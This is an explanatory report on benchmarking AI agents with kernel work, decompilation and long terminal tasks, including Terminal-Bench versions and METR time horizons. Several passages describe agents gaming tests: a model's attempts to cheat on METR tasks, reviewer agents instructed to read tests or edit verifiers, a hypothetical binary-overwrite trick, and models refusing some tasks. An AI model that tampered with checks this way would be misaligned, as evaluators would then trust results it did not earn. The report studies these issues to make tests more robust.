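# Linux kernel work, binary decompilation and long terminal sessions as tests of frontier AI agents

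## What are the three kinds of test?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it issues a command to a computer, reads the output and decides on the next command. Researchers and AI companies test these agents by giving them practical jobs and checking the results. Some of the hardest jobs involve low-level computing. An agent may get a text terminal and a task that would take a skilled person hours. It may have to build or repair the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Or it may have to work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code. To follow any of these tests, you need to know roughly how programs are made and what they run on, and one very small program can show most of this.

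### From source code to machine code and back

Suppose a cinema charges 5 euros for children under 12 and 9 euros for everyone else. In the programming language C, the rule could look like this:

```c
int ticket_price(int age) {
    if (age < 12)
        return 5;
    return 9;
}
```

This is source code, text that people write and read. A processor can't run it. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions of one family of processors, and the file that holds the result is a binary. For the processors in most PCs and servers, a compiler set to produce fast code can shrink the whole function to 16 bytes. Here they are on the left, with their disassembly, the same instructions in readable form, on the right:

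```
31 c0                   xor   eax, eax
83 ff 0b                cmp   edi, 11
0f 9f c0                setg  al
8d 04 85 05 00 00 00    lea   eax, [rax*4+5]
c3                      ret
```

The processor sets a storage slot to 0, compares the age with 11, changes the slot to 1 if the age is greater, then multiplies by 4 and adds 5. A child pays 0 × 4 + 5 = 5 and an adult pays 1 × 4 + 5 = 9. The compiler has replaced the `if` with arithmetic that gives the right prices. It could have produced the same 16 bytes if the programmer had written `age <= 11` and named the function `f`, so nobody could tell from the bytes which version the programmer wrote. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a review of attempts to recover source code, describes compilation as a one-way, many-to-one process.

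The words `ticket_price` and `age` don't appear in the 16 bytes either. Compilers usually put names in a separate part of the binary, the symbol table, which links each name to an address. On request, they also add debugging information that links instructions to source lines and variables. A finished program can run without nearly all of this, and developers commonly remove it before they ship, which is called stripping. On Linux they usually use the command `strip`, whose GNU manual page, *strip(1)*, lists options for discarding every symbol or only the debugging ones. Stripping makes the file smaller and much harder to read. In an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), function names such as `deadlock_search` and `increment_cycle_stats` are replaced by names like `sub_100390`. A stripped binary also lacks a list of functions, and *Behavioral Containment* (2026) explains that analysis tools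 have to work out from the machine code where each function begins and ends.

Disassembly is mostly a matter of looking instructions up. Decompilation, the translation of machine code back into something like source code, is a good deal harder. Engineers built the first decompilers in the 1960s to move programs from one type of computer to another, according to Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, and security analysts now depend on them whenever they lack the source. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) sets out the usual stages. The decompiler loads the file and disassembles it. It then translates the instructions into an intermediate language that doesn't depend on the processor, and maps the possible jumps between blocks of code. From there it infers variables, types and parameters, and prints its best reconstruction. For the cinema function, the output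 would look something like this:

```c
int FUN_00101140(int param_1) {
    return (11 < param_1) * 4 + 5;
}
```

That is valid C and gives the right prices, but the reader now has to guess that `param_1` is an age and that the result is money. Shimane and colleagues make the general point that a decompiler builds new code from whatever information survived compilation, aiming to preserve the program's behaviour, rather than recovering the original source.

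Reverse engineering is broader than decompilation. *Reveree* (2026) defines it as recovering a program's structure and behaviour from its compiled form, without the source. Decompilation is one way to do this, and running the program and observing its output is another. Anyone who runs the cinema binary with a few dozen ages will find its rule without reading any instructions. The same agent can therefore get different results on tests of reverse engineering and decompilation, since it may understand a program without producing any C, or produce readable C that computes the wrong thing.

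### The kernel, containers and virtual machines

The cinema program needs the Linux kernel to show a price on the screen. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system (GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, are unrelated). It controls memory, devices and processes, and ordinary programs reach it through system calls, which are fixed requests such as reading a file or writing to the screen. A crash in the cinema program stops only that program, but a crash in the kernel can stop the whole machine. Like other software, the kernel is written as source code and compiled into a binary, but it is very large, with more than 40 million lines according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

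The command line sits above the kernel, among the ordinary programs. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three layers that people conflate in everyday speech. The terminal carries text in and out. The shell is the program that interprets commands. A command-line tool, such as a compiler or a file search, is a program that the shell starts.

Agents can behave unpredictably, so test builders isolate them from real machines, usually in a container. A container has its own files and programs but shares the host computer's kernel. Sharing the kernel keeps containers lightweight and causes no problems for most terminal work, such as installing a package, repairing a script or training a small model, because these tasks don't replace the kernel.

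An agent working on the kernel itself can compile a new kernel in a container but can't boot it there, because the container runs on the host's kernel. Booting it takes a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The tutorial *Your first Linux kernel hack* gives a minimal example of such work. The reader adds a line to the kernel's start-up function to print a message, rebuilds the kernel, boots it in QEMU (a program that simulates a computer) and finds the message at the top of the boot log.

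Test builders often combine containers and virtual machines. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) uses a container to build each kernel and a virtual machine to boot it, with a disposable layer over the disk so that every attempt starts from a clean state. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system in which agents develop operating systems, packs the compilers, tests and QEMU into one container. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that compiling and testing a single kernel patch can take at least 30 minutes. A small program like the cinema one would compile in well under a second. Crashes add another difficulty, because a kernel bug may appear only under the right configuration and workload, as DAPLab's *kBench & kGym* (2024) points out.

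### How an agent takes a test

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to turn that text into action. The harness passes the model's commands to the computer and the output back to the model, sets limits and records the run. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Terminus 2, a deliberately plain agent for terminal tests. At each step, the model receives the current contents of the terminal and replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to send and a statement of whether the task is complete. After the commands run, the next step begins with the updated terminal. Because a score depends on both the model and the harness, the same model may do better or worse in another harness.

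Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, published a real session of less than five minutes in which Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a backdoor (a hidden way in) that they had planted in a web server. They gave the agent the server's compiled files. It first searched the readable text in the files for suspicious words but found nothing of interest. It then listed the outside functions that each library uses and found that one library used `popen`, which runs shell commands. (Stripping leaves the names of outside functions in place because the system needs them to connect a program to its libraries.) Next, the agent looked up which function called `popen` and found `li_check_debug_header`. It decompiled that function, saw that the function executed text sent by any visitor in an undocumented header, checked that the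 server really used it, and reported the backdoor.

This was a favourable case because the library still carried the function's readable name, which revealed a good deal about it, and the same model solved 37% of the whole set of tasks. The session still shows why the loop matters, since the agent couldn't have written the third command before seeing the output of the second.

A test needs more than an agent and a computer. Pi and colleagues list four components of a terminal task, and the cinema program can supply an example of each:

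- The instruction tells the agent what to achieve: "The file `ticket` is a stripped program. Write a script that gives the same price for every age from 0 to 120."
- The environment is where the agent works, here a container with the binary and a disassembler in it.
- The verifier is the program that checks the result. It could run the binary and the agent's script on all 121 ages and compare the prices.
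- The reference solution is a script that the task's author knows to be correct. It proves that the task is possible and that the verifier accepts a right answer.

Most problems tend to come from the verifier. If it tested only the ages 10, 20 and 30, a script that wrongly charged the child's price up to the age of 15 would pass. A good verifier also ignores what the agent claims. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The verifier should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

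Even a sound verifier can't show whether the agent worked the answer out or remembered it. An agent may remember an answer because of contamination, which is the presence of a task, its solution or its target program in a model's training data. For a kernel bug, the model may already have seen the published fix. Reverse engineering is even more sensitive to contamination. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that merely recognising the program undermines the test, since an agent that knows it is looking at a well-known database already knows most of what it was supposed to discover.

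Then there is the question of how many tries to allow. Models vary from run to run, so researchers repeat each task and often report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass@1 of 50%. The chance that four attempts at a task all fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so its pass@4 is about 94%. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@4 is only 50%. The formula has to be applied to each task separately, because one can't tell these agents apart from pass@1 alone.

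A high pass@4 is useful only if someone can identify the right answer among the four. The cinema's verifier can check the answers, but an analyst with an unknown program has no such check. For work that has to succeed every time, Anthropic suggests a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. At a success rate of 75% per attempt, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, while pass@3 is above 98%.

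### Terminal, kernel and binary

Long terminal tasks are the broadest of the three kinds. The agent gets a container, a shell and a goal, which can come from almost any field: configuring a network, fitting a curve to laboratory data, training a model or repairing a broken installation. Terminal-Bench is the standard collection. A task can be hard even if every command is simple, because commands change the machine and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The agent therefore has to keep track of what it has done and notice when something has gone wrong. The verifier normally checks only the final state of the container, not how the agent reached it.

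Kernel tasks cover a narrower subject, and each step takes more resources. Typically the agent must either get a kernel to compile and boot or repair a crash. In a repair task, it receives a crash report and a small program that triggers the crash, and must change the source so that the crash stops. Live-kBench, built by Huang and colleagues, is a repair benchmark. "Bare Linux kernel" is a loose description of tasks in which the agent works directly with the kernel's source tree, build system, boot log or a crash report. Searches up to late 2026 turn up no benchmark of that name. Kernel and terminal tasks can overlap. For example, one task in the first release of Terminal-Bench was to build a Linux kernel from source and run it in QEMU.

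In binary tasks, the agent gets a compiled program, often stripped of its symbols, without the source code. Some tests require the agent to recover the source, or at least to write code that behaves the same. Others require something that depends on understanding the program, such as the location of a backdoor or a working decoder for a secret file format. SRE-Bench, which Spence and colleagues wrote from scratch to avoid contamination, is of this second kind. Its designers can also raise the difficulty gradually by scrambling or encrypting parts of a program, which makes it harder to inspect without changing what it does. Spence and colleagues found that removing the symbols makes the tasks much harder for agents, while compiler optimisation of the kind that removed the `if` in the cinema example has little effect.

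## Why measure agents on low-level computer work?

Researchers test agents on low-level computer work largely because it is easy to grade, even though kernel builds and stripped binaries are far from most people's jobs. An automated verifier can check whether a kernel boots, or whether a script gives the same ticket prices as the original program, and it can grade thousands of attempts without human judgment. An AI company could also test its agents on legal letters, but a lawyer would have to read each one, and a second lawyer might disagree with the first.

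The work also suits language models, which learn mainly from text. Terminal-Bench's launch announcement lists this as its first reason for testing agents in a terminal. Bin and colleagues add that the terminal's feedback is also text: error messages, logs, and exit codes, the numbers programs return when they finish to show whether they succeeded. An agent on a graphical desktop has to work out the same things from a picture of the screen. Some terminal programs suit language models less well because they redraw the whole screen and wait for single keystrokes. In an early Terminal-Bench run, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to build a Linux kernel but gave up because it chose an editor of this kind and couldn't operate it.

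Popular coding agents such as Cursor and Codex act through the terminal, and their users spend a lot on them. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is good evidence of demand for agents that write and run code, but weaker evidence that the particular jobs in a benchmark are worth paying for.

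Test builders can also keep making the tasks harder. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch that could compile the Linux kernel. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had 100,000 lines of code that could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors. On the same project, the first Opus 4 models had barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 had produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program. Even with Opus 4.6, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. A single project could therefore distinguish between several generations of model, but at $20,000 a run, few people will repeat it often enough to get a success rate.

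### What each kind of task demands

Bin and colleagues divide competence in the terminal into seven parts, from choosing commands and reading their output to recovering from failures and avoiding unwanted side effects. Long terminal tasks especially test one of these parts, keeping track of the machine's state. Suppose an agent upgrades a library in its first hour to get one program running, and the upgrade breaks a second program that the agent doesn't start until the third hour. The error message will concern the second program, so to find the cause, the agent has to remember what it changed two hours earlier or think to check.

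Binary tasks require agents to infer from incomplete evidence. The stripped cinema program still contains the number 11 but not the word `age`. An agent might guess that 11 is an age limit, a seat number or an hour of the day, then look for evidence to distinguish these, such as a nearby message asking for a date of birth.

The main difficulty in kernel work is poor feedback. A crash report shows where the kernel stopped, which may be far from the fault. For example, one part of the kernel may release memory too early, and another part crashes when it tries to use it. Feedback is also slow. If compiling and testing a patch takes half an hour, an agent gets 16 tries in an eight-hour day, so it can't just guess and check. An agent repairing an ordinary script can try a new fix every few seconds.

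### The arithmetic of long tasks

Length makes a task hard even if no single step is. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose that the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then goes wrong for good, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In general, for *n* steps, an error rate *e* and a repaired share *r*,

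$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

| Steps | 99% per step, no repair | 99% per step, nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The agent without repair has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the agent with repair has the same chance at about 693. Cutting unrepaired errors to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same odds, so a gain that is barely visible on short tasks can make a large difference on long ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon described below, attributes most of the recent growth in task length to better reliability and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes, which correspond roughly to *e* and *r*.

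The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Real agents break these assumptions. One bad file can spoil everything built on it, some steps are much harder than others, and the model that repairs the mistakes is the one that made them. In another early Terminal-Bench run, an agent had to fit two known peaks in a light spectrum. It overlooked that the file used a different unit, so it searched in the wrong places. The fit produced nonsense, including negative peak heights, but the agent announced a sanity check and noticed nothing wrong. A repair rate of nine in ten may be realistic for typing errors but far too high for misunderstandings.

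Data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggest that the assumption of independence is far from true. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, compared with the two-thirds that METR observed. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore seem to come from particular tasks that it can't do, rather than from bad luck spread evenly over the steps. The 37% figure shows why small error rates matter, but it would be a poor forecast for any actual agent.

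### METR's time horizon

Steps are also an awkward unit of task length, since one agent may do in a single command what another does in five. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR gets the human times by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses experts' estimates for those.

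The agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%. If *b* is 1, this happens at a quarter of *h*, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The real value of *b* comes from each model's results.

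A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A set of 1,000 one-hour problems doesn't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them in parallel. METR is looking for work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows the earlier steps can understand.

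GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 figure was 14.5 hours until METR corrected an error in its analysis in March 2026. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

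But fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies near or beyond the end of the data, and small changes in the results can shift the estimate a lot. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In the current version of its task set, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It also found that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

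METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But the longer scale is less certain than the old one, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

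*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well.

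Even if human times were exact, a tenfold increase in time horizon wouldn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters when extending a straight line through METR's chart. The trend seems solid, but a single value such as "12 hours" or "a week" is a rough estimate.

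### Do clean checkers flatter the models?

Researchers favour these tasks because they are easy to grade, which also makes them ideal for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a program can check for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Terminal-Bench's first announcement described plans to let developers train agents in the same software that tests them. High scores on checkable tasks might therefore mainly reflect how much companies have trained their models on such tasks.

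Naam, an author and investor, makes this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He argues that mechanically graded tests select for tidy problems, and he compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. Faisal reports that Naam puts the horizon on real work, at 80% success, at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are more than 30 times as long. OpenAI's own figures also suggest a shorter horizon. Its agents complete 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, whereas a model with a 40-hour horizon on this work would finish about 87% of six-hour tasks if *b* were 1. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard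 for employees.

METR concedes much of this. It says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Part of the gap comes from METR's use of contractors who, like new hires, start without knowing the project. An experienced employee would finish the same job sooner, so eight hours on METR's scale may be a much shorter job for someone at OpenAI who knows the code. This difference can hardly account for a factor of more than 30, though.

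A better reply is that agents are also improving on work that nobody selected for its checker. Between March and October 2026, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 13% to 35%, although staff may have changed which tasks they handed over. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends, with very different horizons, in areas outside software such as self-driving and the use of graphical desktops. Much of that evidence comes from other benchmarks, so it is better evidence that the trend extends beyond software than that it extends beyond tasks with checkers. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict, so the reply supports the direction of the trend but not its speed.

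The objection is strongest against using a time horizon to predict how soon AI will do office work or run a research programme. It is weaker against the claim that an agent can do low-level work, because such work in practice often comes with its own checker. An attacker needs an exploit that works, and a company with a crashing server needs the crashes to stop. Kernel developers need more than a patch that passes its tests, because they will have to maintain it for years.

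## What do long terminal tasks measure?

AI companies often quote Terminal-Bench scores when they release a model. A score is the share of attempts in which the agent left the computer in the right state before time ran out. The makers have changed the tasks, time limits and checks several times since releasing the first version in May 2025, and a model's score can change a lot from one version to the next. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0.

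### One task from start to finish

Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first version, which had 80 tasks. One of the easy ones tests whether an agent can learn to use an unfamiliar tool, a custom encryption program that comes with a manual.

The task is stored as a folder of small files. The Dockerfile defines the container, so every attempt starts from the same state. `task.yaml` contains the instruction, `solution.sh` contains the reference solution, and `run-tests.sh` and `test_outputs.py` form the verifier. The harness builds the container, starts the agent and passes it the instruction. In the run that Terminal-Bench published, the agent called the program with `--help`, read how it worked and then completed the task correctly.

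When an agent finishes, the harness runs tests, which might check whether a file exists and has the right contents. The agent gets no partial credit. Because only the final state counts, an agent that tried options at random could get the same score as one that read the manual first. Bin and colleagues find that most evaluations across the field concentrate on the outcome and show much less of how the agent worked.

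### The first three versions

According to Terminal-Bench (2025), the best result on the first version in May 2025 was the 43.2% that Anthropic had reported for its Claude 4 Opus. About a month later, Terminal-Bench's *News* announced that an agent from the company Warp had solved 52%.

Version 2.0 came out in November 2025, with 89 tasks meant to keep the best models below 50%. The makers dropped the easiest tasks and those that nobody could reproduce reliably. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, by Snorkel AI, a data company that contributed tasks and supports the project, gives the example of a task to download a YouTube video, which was repeatedly affected by changes in the site's bot protection. The top agent on the leaderboard, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, still eventually solved 84.7% of the version 2.0 tasks.

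The same release introduced Harbor, the software that has run Terminal-Bench ever since. For every attempt, Harbor starts a fresh container, connects the agent, records the session and runs the verifier. It works with the bare Terminus 2 and with commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Other researchers use it for their own benchmarks.

Some of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine had relied on outside software or websites that had since changed. Eight had given the agent too few resources for at least one valid approach. In others, the instruction didn't match the tests. One task's instruction specified a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different system, so an agent that followed the instruction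 would fail. The repairs raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points and left no task that every agent failed.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs. The order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), so the faults had lowered scores without favouring particular agents much. The harness mattered much more. On version 2.1, moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so in Terminus 2, the plainer harness, the model had mostly been running out of time on tasks it could do.

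Researchers reporting scores on version 2.1 may also have used different limits. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) stopped each attempt after 10 minutes or 64 turns, whichever came first, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allowed five hours. Companies' own figures can also differ from those of the benchmark's makers. OpenAI reported 84.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 82.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The Terminal-Bench team got 75.7% for Luna and 78.4% for Terra, which reverses their order.

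### Version 3.0: harder tasks and stricter checks

By the summer of 2026, Terminal-Bench 2.1 could no longer separate the best models. In late July, GPT-5.5 had 83.4% and Fable 5 had 83.1% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, each with a margin of error of about two points. The testing company Vals AI has since stopped running new models on the benchmark. The top three models in its last results all scored between 85% and 88% (*Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026).

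Version 3.0 had already appeared in July, with a new set of 74 tasks from seven fields. Agents now have to produce chip designs, mathematical proofs, music scores and engineering drawings as well as code, and in some tasks they have a GPU or a network of several containers. The makers wanted the new tasks to be harder and to cover more of the work people might give to an agent with a terminal.

The process for accepting tasks also changed. Justin Bauer, one of the reviewers, describes it in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). For every task, the reference solution must score 1 and an agent that does nothing must score 0. Strong agents then attempt the task, and reviewers read the sessions to see whether failures come from the agent or from a confusing instruction. Other agents are told to cheat. They may read the test files, fake the output or edit the verifier, and if any of them scores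 1, the task goes back for repair.

A second defence is to run the verifier in its own container. If the agent shares a container with the verifier, it can tamper with whatever the verifier relies on. In the cinema task, for example, an agent could overwrite `ticket` with a program that always prints 9 and submit a script that also always prints 9, so the prices would match at every age. With separate containers, the verifier has its own clean copy of `ticket` and receives only the script. Terminal-Bench also keeps the agent's files, so the team can regrade old attempts after repairing a verifier.

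Version 3.0 gives agents internet access because people doing this work would have it too. In the instructions, the team tells agents how much time they have and asks them not to search for solutions or hints to the particular task, a request it calls "surprisingly effective". The request depends on the agent's cooperation, though, and the team later removed two tasks because their solutions were public.

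Even this review missed some faults. Bauer checked the hardest tasks again after they had passed and found a small number that agents couldn't solve as written. In some, the verifier expected something different from what the instruction described. In others, the time limit was too short for the work the reference solution assumed. A task that no agent solves may therefore be very hard or broken, and the score is the same in both cases.

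### The drop from 2.1 to 3.0

The table shows the same models on three versions of Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench published the figures for 2.1 and 3.0 together. Version 4.0 followed in August, and its figures come from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

| Model | Company | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
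| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

The models scored lower on the second test because the tasks were different, not because the models had got worse. Reviewers wanted tasks on which strong agents still failed for good reasons, so low scores at launch were part of the design. Fable 5's scores, 84% on the first test and 34% on the second, don't show what share of all terminal work it can do.

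The gaps between the models are more informative. Fable 5 was 4.9 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 and 12.7 points ahead on 3.0. Grok 4.5 was level with Opus 4.8 on 2.1 but fell behind it on 3.0. All of these models could do most of the tasks in version 2.1, so those tasks didn't help distinguish them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on version 3.0, practically tying with Fable 5 at the top. Sol took more actions but used about half as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and its run cost about 40% less. Fable 5 produced much more text for each command.

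On version 4.0, where both models ran at their highest effort setting, Fable 5 moved ahead of Sol, with 44.5% against 37.3%. Sol now used slightly more tokens, 4.4 billion against 3.8 billion, though the two versions may not count tokens in the same way. Sol was still much cheaper, at $2,500 for the whole run against $7,300. The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, or 330 in all. If that is right, each success cost about $20 with Sol and $50 with Fable 5, so Sol is the better buy when someone can recognise a failed attempt and try again.

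### Why 3.0 and 4.0 scores aren't comparable

Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds no new tasks but repairs the existing ones, starting with their time and resource limits. The team ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then looked for a setting at which resources no longer affected the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the best models rarely or never reach. A failure on 4.0 is therefore more likely to mean that the agent couldn't do the task than that it was too slow.

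The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two had become too easy, as every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Models refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and the last two had unresolved faults or didn't work on every platform.

All of this affects the scores. Removing a task that every model solves lowers them, and removing one that models refuse raises them. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0, equivalent to solving 25 of 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight of the tasks that were later removed, their removal would have raised its score only to 25 out of 66, or 37.9%, but its new score was 44.5%. So at least 6.6 points of its gain came from something else, such as longer limits, repaired tasks, different settings or luck. Grok 4.5 lost 5.4 points, but it also switched from Cursor's harness to xAI's own. Nobody can tell from these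 figures how much any single change affected either model's score.

The new version numbers are meant to prevent such comparisons. As in a common scheme for software, each of the three numbers has a fixed meaning. A change in the first, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means that the agents' tasks or resources have changed and everyone has to rerun their agents. A change in the second means that only the verifiers have changed, so the team can regrade the saved files. A change in the third, such as a documentation fix, leaves old scores valid.

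Version 4.1 is a regrade that keeps the same 66 tasks but updates the verifiers, and the scores have changed little. In Snorkel AI's listings, Opus 5.5 rose from 64.8% to 65.8% and Sonnet 5.5 from 61.8% to 63.9%. Fable 5.2 shares first place with Opus 5.5.

### The latest scores on 4.0

Three groups of results were available by late November 2026. The first is Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, which it runs with grants from several sponsors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are on it. Snorkel AI reproduces these scores. The second comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that specialises in testing models, which reports its independent runs in *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The third is OpenAI's published score for its own model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports.

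| Model | Company | Score on 4.0 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 67.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 65.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 64.8% | Terminal-Bench leaderboard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 64.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 61.8% | Terminal-Bench leaderboard |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 60.9% | Terminal-Bench leaderboard |
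| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 58.2% | Terminal-Bench leaderboard |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 50.3% | OpenAI |

Kimi K3.1 Pro appears twice, with scores 6.3 points apart. It is first in one ranking and third in the other, so we can't tell from the table which model is best. The table does show rapid progress. The best model in July, Opus 5, scores 53.9% on the same leaderboard, and Opus 5.5 passed it by almost 11 points two months later.

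Costs have fallen even faster. Sonnet 5, released at the end of June, scored 12.4% using 21.6 billion tokens, which cost $9,600. GPT-6 Luna, released less than three months later, scored 16.4% for about $100.

### Do hand-written tasks resemble everyday work?

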